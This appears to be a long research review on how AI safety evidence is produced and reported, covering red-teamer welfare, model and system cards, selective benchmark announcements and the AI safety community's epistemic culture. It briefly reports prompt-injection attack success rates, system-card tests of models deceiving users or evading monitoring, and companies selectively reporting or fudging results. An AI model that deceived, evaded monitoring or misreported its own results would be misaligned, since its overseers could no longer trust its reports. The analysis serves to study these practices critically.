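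In 1972 James Anderson wrote that if a "tiger team" of hired attackers fails to break into a computer system, the system's security is unknown. He added that no known tiger team had yet failed. If skilled attackers nearly always find something, a report without findings should first raise doubts about the search, including whether a manager restricted it.

"Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe," Paras said, because companies have a separate measurement stage for that. The public may not know that the two are separate. OpenAI featured red-teaming prominently on the launch page for its video generator Sora in 2024, and a reader could easily have concluded that the product had passed a test.

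### The strain of the work and who stays

Red-teamers have to read or look at disturbing material and help create it. Testing for hate speech may mean spending hours thinking like a racist. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this role-playing carries risks beyond those of content moderation, in which people review what others have posted. They cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which red-teamers reported intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and moral injury (distress at having acted against one's own values).

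Pendse and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual character whenever she answered a question wrongly. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. They still reacted, but less strongly, when they communicated with her only by text. The experiment makes it plausible that role-playing with a chatbot can cause distress, but doesn't show how common or lasting such distress is among red-teamers. Anthropic's crowdworkers reported positive feelings about their tasks. Gillespie and colleagues say there is little empirical research on the subject.

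Most of the companies in the Chinese interviews offered no formal psychological support. One participant said staff had to "take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Where support exists, people may avoid it because they fear for their jobs or feel ashamed to ask, so low use does not prove that they are well. Gillespie and colleagues make this point about organisers who called a public event safe because nobody had visited the on-call therapists. Similarly, a red-team exercise without findings does not prove safety.

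The strain can change who does the work, though this example is one person's account of one company. The e-commerce engineer, one of the two women Ren and colleagues interviewed, said most of the people testing for AI-generated pornography were men when she joined. A male colleague who resigned told her the images affected his sex life. Other men who felt uncomfortable left or moved to other tasks. Managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit, so they gave the work to women until women did all of it.

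Turnover could also weaken the testing. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who handle harmful content for AI companies, concludes that the necessary expertise takes time to develop, and recommends support for recruitment, retention and well-being. The people who stay may be those the material upsets least, and they might come to label fewer answers as harmful, but none of these studies tested that possibility. Most of the Chinese participants had done the work only briefly, but this doesn't show that people leave quickly, because the occupation was new.

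Pay and contracts also affect red-teaming. Employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers submitted many near-identical prompts to finish more tasks and earn more, so a large number of attempts may contain only a few distinct ideas.

### Whether red-teaming is for show

Critics have asked whether red-teaming is "security theater", a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting them. Pearce called red-teaming "kind of a waste of time" when developers have no process for acting on the results. The boss who wanted the blue team to win and the company that aimed to be second least compliant both fit this criticism. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research but used no internal information, say it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find are ever fixed.

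But red teams find real faults. The weather team found a serious one. Singh and colleagues also describe a Google DeepMind study in which one language model wrote prompts to provoke another. The researchers found that an offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the second model's training data and recommended removing it before future training. The red team for the virtual try-on app told engineers where the faults were and how to fix them. The tester's remark that results fell short "in the beginning" suggests that the results later improved.

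There is much less evidence about completed repairs, because none of these studies followed a fault from its discovery through the repair to a second test. They better support the narrower criticism that a company can search seriously for faults and then make an empty claim. The weather testers did their job, and the failure came later, when the leaders stopped them. To judge whether an exercise was for show, an outsider should therefore ask what would have happened if the red team had found something serious.

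A developer could answer by publishing how many serious faults its red team reported, how many it fixed, how many reappeared in a second test, and whether any delayed the release. It could do this without revealing details that would help attackers. But Singh and colleagues warn that disclosure in general might lead companies to make tests easier or less frequent. A company that must publish its fault count has a reason to hire a less thorough red team, so the count would mean little unless someone independent could also examine how thoroughly the team had tested.

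## How model cards and system cards are written

The people who write model cards and system cards decide which test results to include and which qualifiers readers see first. Researchers have tallied the contents of thousands of published cards but know much less about how people write them.

### What the original proposal asked for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, nearly all of them then at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted every released machine-learning model to come with a one- or two-page record of what it was for, how well it worked and for whom. Makers of electronic components already supplied datasheets giving performance under different conditions, but developers of machine-learning models had no standard tests or standard way to report results.

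Much of the proposal concerned breaking results down by group. As a graduate student, Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later research with colleagues showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure would hide this, and separate figures for women and for Black people could too. Mitchell and colleagues recall a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which judges reasoned that a company with many female secretaries and many Black factory workers could not have discriminated against Black women, even though the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

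The template has nine sections, ranging from basic details such as the version and date to ethical considerations and caveats. One section covers intended uses and uses to avoid, an idea that Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. They also asked developers to explain why they chose their measures. A developer who followed the template would report most of the important qualifiers alongside the model's score.

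In proposing model cards, Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies might disclose less than academics and that it might not be possible to describe the training data. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) points out that they also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer.

### What developers filled in

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) compared the proposal with 132 published documents. Fifty came from Hugging Face, which calls the description of every model it hosts a "model card", whatever it contains. Another 28 came from companies and 24 from GitHub, a code-sharing site where the researchers found few other model cards. The remaining 30 were GitHub descriptions that did not mention model cards, included for comparison.

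The researchers first tried to judge how well each document covered each topic, but their raters disagreed too often, so they instead used 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a topic appeared at all. Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information were missing from more than half of the documents. Only 32% of the documents named uses to avoid, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, or gave measurements to support their statements about ethics.

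Checking only whether a topic appears makes the documents look better than they are. On ethics, one company wrote only that it had tried to avoid bias "by not including demographic data in the model". A model can still treat groups differently because of other details, such as postcodes, and a developer can find this out only by testing it on each group. The chip maker Nvidia gave much more useful detail about a model that detects people in images, warning that it might miss objects smaller than ten by ten pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and anything in dark lighting.

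Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face on a much larger scale. In October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models, about 43% of which had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most of the undocumented ones had few users. The researchers used a program to search the 32,111 cards for keywords and identify which sections had been filled in.

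| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were far more likely to describe how they had trained a model than how they had tested it. A program that sorted sentences by topic detected performance results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections. That would be about 4% of all the cards, although the program may have missed some results and developers may have reported others under a different heading.

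In the model cards of the 100 most popular models, 89.2% of limitations sections included a disclaimer, for instance that the model was "not intended for production", and about 30% discussed gaps or biases in the data. Disclaimers warn users that they are responsible for what happens, but unlike Nvidia's list, they don't help users predict when the model will fail.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether popular models have better cards. Liang and colleagues found that the top 100 cards were 2.73 times as long as the average card, while Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between the cards of the 100 most downloaded models and those of the next 270. But Bhat and colleagues compared samples of only 20 and 30 cards, all from widely used models, and samples that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

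For *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej collected 43 ethical requirements from 26 sets of guidelines, three documentation templates and several studies of model cards, then checked ten model cards for them. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the trending cards covered 11. Nearly all ten cards described the model's purpose, but none explained the trade-offs its developers had made, such as giving up some accuracy for fairness.

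The template is partly responsible for these gaps, because Mitchell and colleagues' proposal covers only 20 of the 43 requirements. Ten cards are too few to show how common the gaps are. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may regard cards as marketing tools. That would explain why the cards describe a model's abilities in detail and its risks in general terms, but so would a lack of time or guidance. The researchers would have needed to ask the developers why they wrote the cards this way.

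### Who writes the cards, and for whom

The richest interviews on the subject are in Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024). Widder interviewed 75 technologists between early 2021 and late 2023, usually for about an hour each. Asked which tasks felt like a chore, they most commonly named the "paperwork" needed to release a system, which often included a model card. One person said managers handed out these tasks at random, like homework. A machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out the release steps for one product and then had to do them for every later one.

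In these accounts, much of the writing happens near the end of a project. They also suggest that the writer may not have run the tests and may have to ask colleagues what they did. Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues (2024), in *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence*, report severe reluctance to use documentation checklists, which they attribute partly to the tedium of gathering information and partly to doubts about whether checklists work. In their review, 78% of the formats required people to fill in everything by hand.

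Sometimes nobody on the development team writes the card. Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the cards that Bhat and colleagues examined. In Liang and colleagues' collection, 639 cards covered environmental impact, and 542 of those contained a passage that model-building software had inserted automatically. Researchers have since used language models to write cards, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). A language model can summarise what developers have recorded but can't recover unrecorded test results.

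Cards are written mostly for other engineers. Arnold and colleagues found that 61% of the intended audiences for the formats they reviewed were developers and 11% were end users. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, showed different kinds of card to ten experts and then to analysts without formal training in machine learning. One expert thought the standard card was fantastic for an engineer but doubted that it met a client's needs. Another said that cards were "difficult to make, which is why these are not very informative".

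To move the writing of model cards to an earlier stage, Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that displays a card's sections beside the code while a data scientist works. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those who had the tool thought more carefully about ethical concerns. It might help developers record limitations that they notice during the work and would otherwise forget by the release date, although a short laboratory task doesn't reproduce the pressure from managers to deliver a product.

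There is hardly any evidence about what lawyers or communications staff remove from a draft. Readers of a published card can't tell whether someone deleted a result or the test was never run. To find out, researchers would need the drafts, or interviews with people who had seen them and were free to talk.

### Whether numbers crowd out experience

According to Widder, engineers tend to see ethics as subjective and therefore less important than building systems. Some of the people Widder interviewed tried to raise its standing by making it look more like engineering, with measurements and standard forms. Widder's main argument is that this has partly succeeded, but that as model cards and similar forms gain authority, it becomes harder for someone to raise a problem they know about from their own life.

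One engineer wanted to automate his team's model cards. "A lot of filling out the model card is subjective," he complained, since a colleague with the same model and data might give different answers. His team was building software to calculate the answers, and he wasn't sure the work needed a person at all.

He was right that inter-rater reliability was a problem, but automation would only partly solve it. Software can calculate an error rate for each age group and get the same result every time. Somebody still has to decide whether age matters, where one group ends and the next begins, and how large a difference is acceptable. If those decisions are built into the software, later users may not realise that anyone made them. Two people who give different answers to a question about harm may also have noticed different things.

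In a second case, a woman of colour was developing virtual reality software that gave every user white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for features to help people with one hand. She first cited research on diversity and the prospect of more users, and then told her team how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. The company made the hands grey and told her nobody had asked for the other features.

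The case shows that her colleagues disregarded her experience, but it is weaker evidence that numbers were the cause. Her research papers also failed to persuade them, and she said a request from paying customers would have counted. No model card was involved, so the link between the spread of such forms and the dismissal of complaints like hers is Widder's interpretation. The interviews make it plausible, but Widder did not compare teams that used the forms with teams that didn't.

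Widder proposes that developers keep measuring but adopt "humble technical practices", which means stating clearly what their measurements cannot show. The history of face recognition supports combining measurement with personal experience. Buolamwini's experience revealed a fault that standard tests had missed, and measurement then showed how many other people it affected. A card could record both if it had a section for problems reported by users, including those nobody had measured yet.

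### What a fixed form makes visible

The strongest reply to Widder is that a fixed form makes omissions visible. Unlike a red team's results table, a form with a heading for emotional dependence requires the writer to report a result, admit that there is none or leave an obvious blank. Liang and colleagues could count missing limitations sections only because the template included one. The same applies to users' lived experience. If a heading for their complaints were left empty, readers would at least know that the developer had nothing to report or had not asked.

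However, a form reveals only the omissions that its designers thought of. People can also fill it in without thinking, as when software inserted the environmental passages. Developers may also face no consequences for leaving a visible gap. Hugging Face offered a template and training materials, yet only one of the 50 cards that Bhat and colleagues sampled there mentioned bias or ethics. The site could refuse to list a model until its developer had filled in the limitations section, but it would also have to check that the section contained more than a disclaimer.

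### From two pages to more than 300

Leading developers now publish system cards far longer than Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Willison (2026) reports in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had 319 pages.

The subjects have changed as well. A model card describes a trained model, while a system card also covers the safeguards around it and the ways people use it. According to its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 23 pages on alignment, including whether the model deceives users or disobeys restrictions, 28 on how well people can monitor it, and about one on factual errors. It also has sections on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. Only one heading in the sections on safety, robustness, health and alignment names a group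 of users, those under 18, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had wanted results for many groups.

Long cards have room for qualifiers that a two-page card would leave out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs all safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available in its products, because most people use the model that way. Reasoning here means the text a model produces to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI assesses capabilities at the highest setting, to find out the most the model can do. Each choice makes sense by itself, but a reader who combines the results may assume that both describe the model at the same setting. Users who select the highest setting don't know whether the safety scores still apply.

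A developer may also release one model in two configurations, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the configuration for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A report of what the model refuses therefore needs to state which configuration it covers.

Unlike model cards, system cards have no common template, and even one company's cards can change from release to release. In September 2026, OpenAI put its results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, in section 5.1 of the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has them in sections 2.2.3 and 2.2.6, as part of an assessment of severe risks that came near the end of the earlier card. The new order may be better, but a reader who wants to know whether a test has disappeared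 has to compare two long documents, because a dropped test doesn't leave an empty heading.

Few people do this, and those who do have to be selective. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of the material had to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looked exactly as expected, and that he had tried to skip it. Skipping helps a reader find news in a long document, but makes them less likely to notice that a routine test is missing. Readers do find important details, however. Willison's post drew attention to a passage in the June card about measures that make Claude less effective at helping to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic had disclosed the measures, but many customers probably learned of them from such posts.

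### One sentence about harmful requests

Few people read the whole card, so readers get much of the safety claim from the summary at the front. In the executive summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model "maintained high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests". In the same sentence, Anthropic adds that the model refused harmless requests about as rarely as any recent model.

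The sentence is based on two tests. In the first, testers send the model a harmful request with no earlier conversation, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmless. The share of harmless answers differs from the refusal rate, because a model may answer harmlessly without refusing, for example by explaining why a drug is dangerous instead of how to make it. In the second, testers send harmless requests and count the refusals. The second result is important for interpreting the first, because a model can raise its score on harmful requests by refusing too much.

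The table lists the qualifiers a reader would need and where Anthropic gives them.

| Qualifier | In the sentence itself | In the sentences that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the conversation | "Single-turn" | Longer conversations were in line with Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Cost in refused harmless requests | Among the lowest of recent models | – |
| Models used for comparison | "Any recent model", for refusals only | Claude Opus 4.8, for longer conversations |
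| Instructions given to the model | – | Results were better on claude.ai, with safety instructions, than without any |
| Known weaknesses | – | Answers sometimes too long and detailed where the aim is to reduce harm |
| The rate itself | "High" | – |
| Number of prompts and margin of error | – | – |
| Languages | – | – |
| Who or what judged the answers | – | – |

"Single-turn" is probably the most valuable qualifier in the sentence, because without it the claim would seem to cover longer conversations too. "High" is the weakest part, because it could mean 99.9% or 95%, and a model at 95% would give 50 times as many harmful answers as one at 99.9%.

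The qualifier about instructions matters most to businesses. On claude.ai, its own chat service, Anthropic gives the model standing instructions for handling sensitive subjects. A firm that builds its own product on the model starts without them, so the weaker result initially applies to its product. If the firm tells customers that Claude scored well on Anthropic's safety tests, it may be citing a result for a setup it does not use. Anthropic's summary includes the information that would prevent this mistake, but in a different sentence from the main claim.

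Other summaries keep different qualifiers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. This sentence includes the size of the test and the kind of work, and it makes clear that the result counts flags rather than confirmed misbehaviour. The full card's contents list includes section 8.6, on simulating the model's behaviour on OpenAI's internal coding work.

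"Half as many" leaves out how many flags there were. If Sol had received 20 flags and Astra 10 on the same number of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's true rate would run from about a quarter of Sol's to slightly above it, so the difference could be due to chance. With 2,000 flags for Sol and 1,000 for Astra, the interval would run from about 46% to 54% of Sol's rate, which would be firm evidence that Astra's rate was about half of Sol's.

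For factual errors, the way testers choose questions can matter as much as the error rate they report. The one test that the GPT-6 Astra card lists under this heading measures performance "in cases flagged by users". These are cases where people ran into trouble, but they may favour a new model if they come from conversations with an old one. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, but only 40 of those errors are on the same questions. If the test used only the 100 questions that the old model got wrong, the developer could report that the new model makes 60% fewer errors. A test on a random sample of all conversations would show that the two models are equally accurate overall.

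### What change logs reveal about the writing

There seems to be no published study in which a researcher observed a developer writing a system card. The nearest evidence is the change logs in which companies list corrections made after publication.

Later corrections show that system card writers work with material that is still changing. In April, one day after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but that came from an older one. It also corrected its account of an outside group's findings to match the latest version of the group's report. Anthropic (2026) admitted that its June card described a change in how it graded one test, although the published scores came from runs without that change.

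Developers sometimes add qualifiers to a card after publishing it. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and expanded its section on alignment six days later. The additions included a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Anyone who read the card on the day of release, as many journalists probably did, would have missed the warning.

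Another correction to the June card changed the safety claim. The executive summary had described the risk from misalignment as "low", while section 2.4 called it "very low". On 25 June Anthropic changed the summary to "very low", which made the claim stronger, but the change log mentions no new test. The mismatch may have been a copying error, the people writing the two parts may have judged the risk differently, or somebody may have revised the rating in one place and forgotten the other. An ethnographer who had followed the drafts could have found out which explanation was right.

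## Which results companies announce at a release

Many people who never open a system card read the announcement of a new model. It is usually a blog post with a few charts, so its writers have to choose among their colleagues' results. Researchers can tally which results companies chose, but it is much harder to find out why.

### 231 benchmarks in 139 releases

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They chose developers that did well in a public ranking of chatbots and appeared in Stanford University's annual AI report. Seven of the developers were Western, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four were Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers read the main announcement of each model and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned, 231 in all.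 They found no benchmarks for 27 models. They left out model cards, technical documents and research papers because they wanted to know what companies advertise to the general public.

They then sorted the benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured, because the companies' labels varied. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it as one. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI once used it to show "cost-efficient intelligence". One researcher assigned the categories, and the others reviewed them and discussed doubtful cases, so the study has no measure of inter-rater reliability. This limitation matters for the counts by subject but hardly affects the counts of how often each benchmark appeared.

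| Number of developers or releases | Benchmarks featured by this many developers | Benchmarks featured in this many releases |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| Two | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| Three | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Four or more | 13.8% | 35.5% |

The most popular benchmark, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. A reader who wants to compare two new models will therefore often find few tests in common. This is partly because the models differed in purpose and because 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, which left other developers little time to adopt them.

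A company can mislead readers by choosing which scores to announce, even when every score is correct. Suppose two models are equally good, and luck decides which scores higher on each of 20 independent benchmarks. Each developer has about an 87% chance of leading on at least eight of them. If it announces only those eight, readers see a model that wins every comparison. Google gave readers more information when it launched Gemini Ultra. Grill recounts that it announced the model had beaten the best earlier results on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks. Readers could tell that the model had not done so on the other two, although Google had still chosen the 32.

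### The missing safety benchmarks

Baack and colleagues report that "not a single benchmark" in their collection dealt with bias, potential harms or safety. They found none, for example, that tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

The count of zero is probably slightly too low. Baack and colleagues have a category for health benchmarks, which they define as covering the accuracy and safety of answers about, for example, symptoms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, published in November 2025, also has a safety section with a chart about prompt injection. The researchers recorded only benchmarks that companies mentioned explicitly, so they may have left out a chart with a general title.

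In that section Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 was "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model". This ranks the model without giving the level of risk, which the chart shows. Under the heading "Still susceptible to prompt injection", Willison lists the attack success rates for two rivals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 12.5% after one attempt and 92.0% after 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had rates of 12.6% and 87.8%. A model could do better than both and still be tricked by most attackers who kept trying. Anthropic also wrote that Opus 4.5 was the best-aligned frontier model from any developer, but qualified this claim with "we suspect".

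The study mainly shows where safety results appear, not whether companies obtain them. The contents list of Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 includes tests of child safety, bias, honesty and malicious use. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described the level of misaligned behaviour as "low" and similar to that of Opus 4.8, and referred readers to the system card for the full assessment. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) has a separate section on safety and alignment, after the sections on performance and science. These examples all come from one company, and nobody seems to have repeated the study's count for 2026.

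### A story of progress

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks in announcements less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. They base this partly on companies' increasing use of tests they made themselves. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks they had wholly or partly created, more than half of them from 2025. OpenAI alone featured ten of its own. A company that writes the test can choose a task its model does well, although it may also be the first to need a test of that task.

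The researchers closely examined five general-knowledge benchmarks, two of which were also meant to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches skilled people across most tasks. A high score on such a test suggests progress towards that goal, even if the questions are mostly about science and mathematics.

Criticism of a test seemed to make little difference. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the mentions of the test in the collection came after that report. But the test had come out only in January and was still spreading, so it's impossible to tell from this figure how many companies would have used it without the criticism.

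*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more generous reading of release reports. The researchers looked for errors in benchmarks that at least two of five recent reports had featured. They call these benchmarks "load-bearing evidence" of capability because several developers had chosen them independently. They used this assumption to pick benchmarks and did not test it. It also fits the minority of benchmarks that more than one developer featured much better than the 63.2% that only one featured.

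### How a test helps to make an ability

Grill argues that companies select which results to report and also help to create the reported abilities through how they set up tests. Grill calls capabilities "contested constructions" because people with an interest in the outcome decide what counts as an ability, and others may dispute their decision. Google's "general" score for Gemini Ultra is an example. Grill also calls capabilities "situated accomplishments" because a model achieves something only together with a user, a prompt and the surrounding software. For example, some users found that promising a chatbot a tip could lead to better answers.

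The scoring rule can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Grill cites research showing this for "emergent capabilities", which large models seemed to gain without warning. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and the rule gives credit only for completing all ten. A model that improves steadily at each step will score near zero until it completes most steps reliably, and then its score will rise quickly.

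| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

Steady progress on the individual steps of a task would look like almost no progress and then a leap if only the whole task were scored. A developer might therefore truthfully announce that a model had completed none of a set of dangerous ten-step tasks, even though the model could already do half of the steps and a moderately better successor could complete many of the tasks.

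Safeguards raise a newer version of the same problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the model's safeguards diverted some responses to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rate on those tasks was 17.6%, and the overall rate was 22.0%, just behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. Testing without the safeguards would measure a model that the public can't use, but a score that includes them could change whenever Anthropic adjusted them. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, explains that testers' more ordinary choices at every stage, such as how to word the prompt, can also change the final score.

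These examples support a modest version of Grill's argument, that the published description of an ability depends on how somebody tested it. They don't show that the ability exists only because of the test. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can do so even if no benchmark measures it, so a missing test is a poor reason to feel reassured. Grill proposes that developers call a score "test agreement" instead of "accuracy", which would remind readers that the number describes a match with selected answers, though they still wouldn't know who selected them.

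### Safety claims without guarantees

Release announcements contain few safety scores, so something else must persuade people that the models are safe enough. Spelda and Stritecky argue that the routines around the tests do this. They borrow the idea of "securitization" from scholars of migration and terrorism policy, who argued that organisations gain the authority to declare what is safe by carrying out such routines.

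1. Training on human preferences adapts a model to follow instructions. It could guarantee safety only if it removed every harmful ability, but people give incomplete and inconsistent feedback, and the model that learns from this feedback may generalise it wrongly.
2. Red-teaming can't find everything that the training missed, and further training can undo the protection. In one study they cite, fewer than 100 examples were enough to break a model's safety training.
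3. Policymakers want guarantees anyway. Companies respond with visible routines and public statements, in which they tacitly acknowledge the shortcomings and promise research to deal with them.
4. These routines change the public idea of AI safety, until governments accept preference training and red-teaming as sufficient. Spelda and Stritecky's main example is President Biden's executive order of 2023.

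The first two steps are well supported, but they rule out only guarantees. The third step therefore depends on whether policymakers wanted a guarantee or only evidence that the risk was low, which tests could partly provide.

The last step is the weakest, since an official may demand red-team results, as the order did, because a company's assurance is not enough. Spelda and Stritecky themselves raise another possibility, that the order included red-teaming because of a successful partnership between government and industry. They collected no new data that could decide between the two explanations. Interviews with the officials who drafted the order would help, as would an experiment in which people read the same safety claim with and without a description of the red-teaming behind it.

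The announcements fit their argument but don't confirm it. If people trust the routine, a company has little need to put a safety score in its blog post. But a company would also leave out the score if its customers cared more about coding than safety.

### What the documents cannot show

A release announcement shows which results a company chose to report, but not how people made that choice, what they rejected or what they hoped to achieve. When Baack and colleagues describe benchmarks as marketing tools, they infer that purpose from a pattern in what companies announce. People who worked at the companies can sometimes explain how the company chose its results and why.

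In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models on how fully they covered subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. They also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit developers. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta had described its bias tests in detail for several early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. One company interviewee said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same person said evaluations often ran only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

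Other interviewees gave less calculating reasons, including a lack of staff and good tests. These could explain why a developer never reported something, but they are less convincing if the developer used to report it and stopped. Even so, ten anonymous accounts can't show why a particular company left out a result.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave more specific testimony about Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. In an interview reported by The Decoder, he said the "results were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks. Counting benchmark names could not have revealed this, but outsiders noticed it soon after the release. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but he was also admitting a fault in work published while he was there.

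A company's ties to a test can stay hidden as well. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, after secretly funding the benchmark's creation. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train the model on the questions. The score may have been fair, but readers had no reason to question it until the funding became known.

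### Telling ordinary reasons from publicity

A company can have good reasons to change the tests it features. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for mental health chatbots, notes that new models may score near the maximum on the old tests or have abilities that no existing test covers. It adds that a company may release a model and a test together to make the model look better than its rivals. These explanations have different implications that researchers could check.

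| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The old test is saturated | The company drops it once all leading models score near the top, even if its own model is first | Every leading model's score on the dropped test |
| The model has a new ability | The company keeps reporting the new test later, even after a rival overtakes it | Announcements over several releases |
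| Safety results belong in the system card | The card contains the poor results as well as the good ones | A full list of the tests the company ran |
| The company wants publicity | It drops tests on which its model trails or has got worse | The omitted scores, and ideally drafts or minutes |

More than one explanation may be right, since a saturated test also makes a dull headline.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests whether companies tune their models to certain benchmarks or report scores selectively. The researchers compared nine recent benchmarks reported by at least one of eight leading developers with ten reported by none of them. Models appeared more capable on the reported benchmarks by 0.12 units, or between two and three months of progress at the paper's estimated rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large, so the result was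 not statistically significant.

This is some evidence against large-scale gaming, but it doesn't rule out selective announcements. The researchers put a benchmark in the reported group if any of the eight developers had ever published a score on it. If a company featured one benchmark in March and a different one in June, each time because its model was ahead, both would be in the reported group. A better check would use scores from independent testers to compare, for each release, the model's rank on the benchmarks in the announcement with its rank on those left out.

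Outsiders often can't see the safety test scores that companies leave out of their announcements. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a study of how developers report tests on chemical and biological risks, recommends that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. A developer could likewise name, before testing begins, a few safety tests whose results it will announce whatever they are. It could still change the list for the next model, but only before it knew that model's scores.

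## What the AI safety research community accepts as evidence

Many of the people who test models, advise governments on AI or run independent evaluations come from one research community, with its own forums, funders and training programmes. The habits of its members can affect a safety claim long before a company decides how to word it.

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used the term "epistemic culture" for the shared habits by which a group decides what it knows. She compared particle physicists with molecular biologists and found that both did respectable science but handled doubtful results differently. The physicists put much of their effort into understanding their own detector's errors. When a procedure failed, the biologists tended to vary it and try again without working out what had gone wrong.

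### Where the community forms its views

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues applied the term to AI safety in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the team chose the subject in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. They studied people who share an interest in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and existential risk, the danger of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They argue that these overlapping groups form a single community with its own values and methods of producing knowledge. They base this on an analysis of four "core sites": web forums and career advice, forecasting, research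 papers, and prize competitions.

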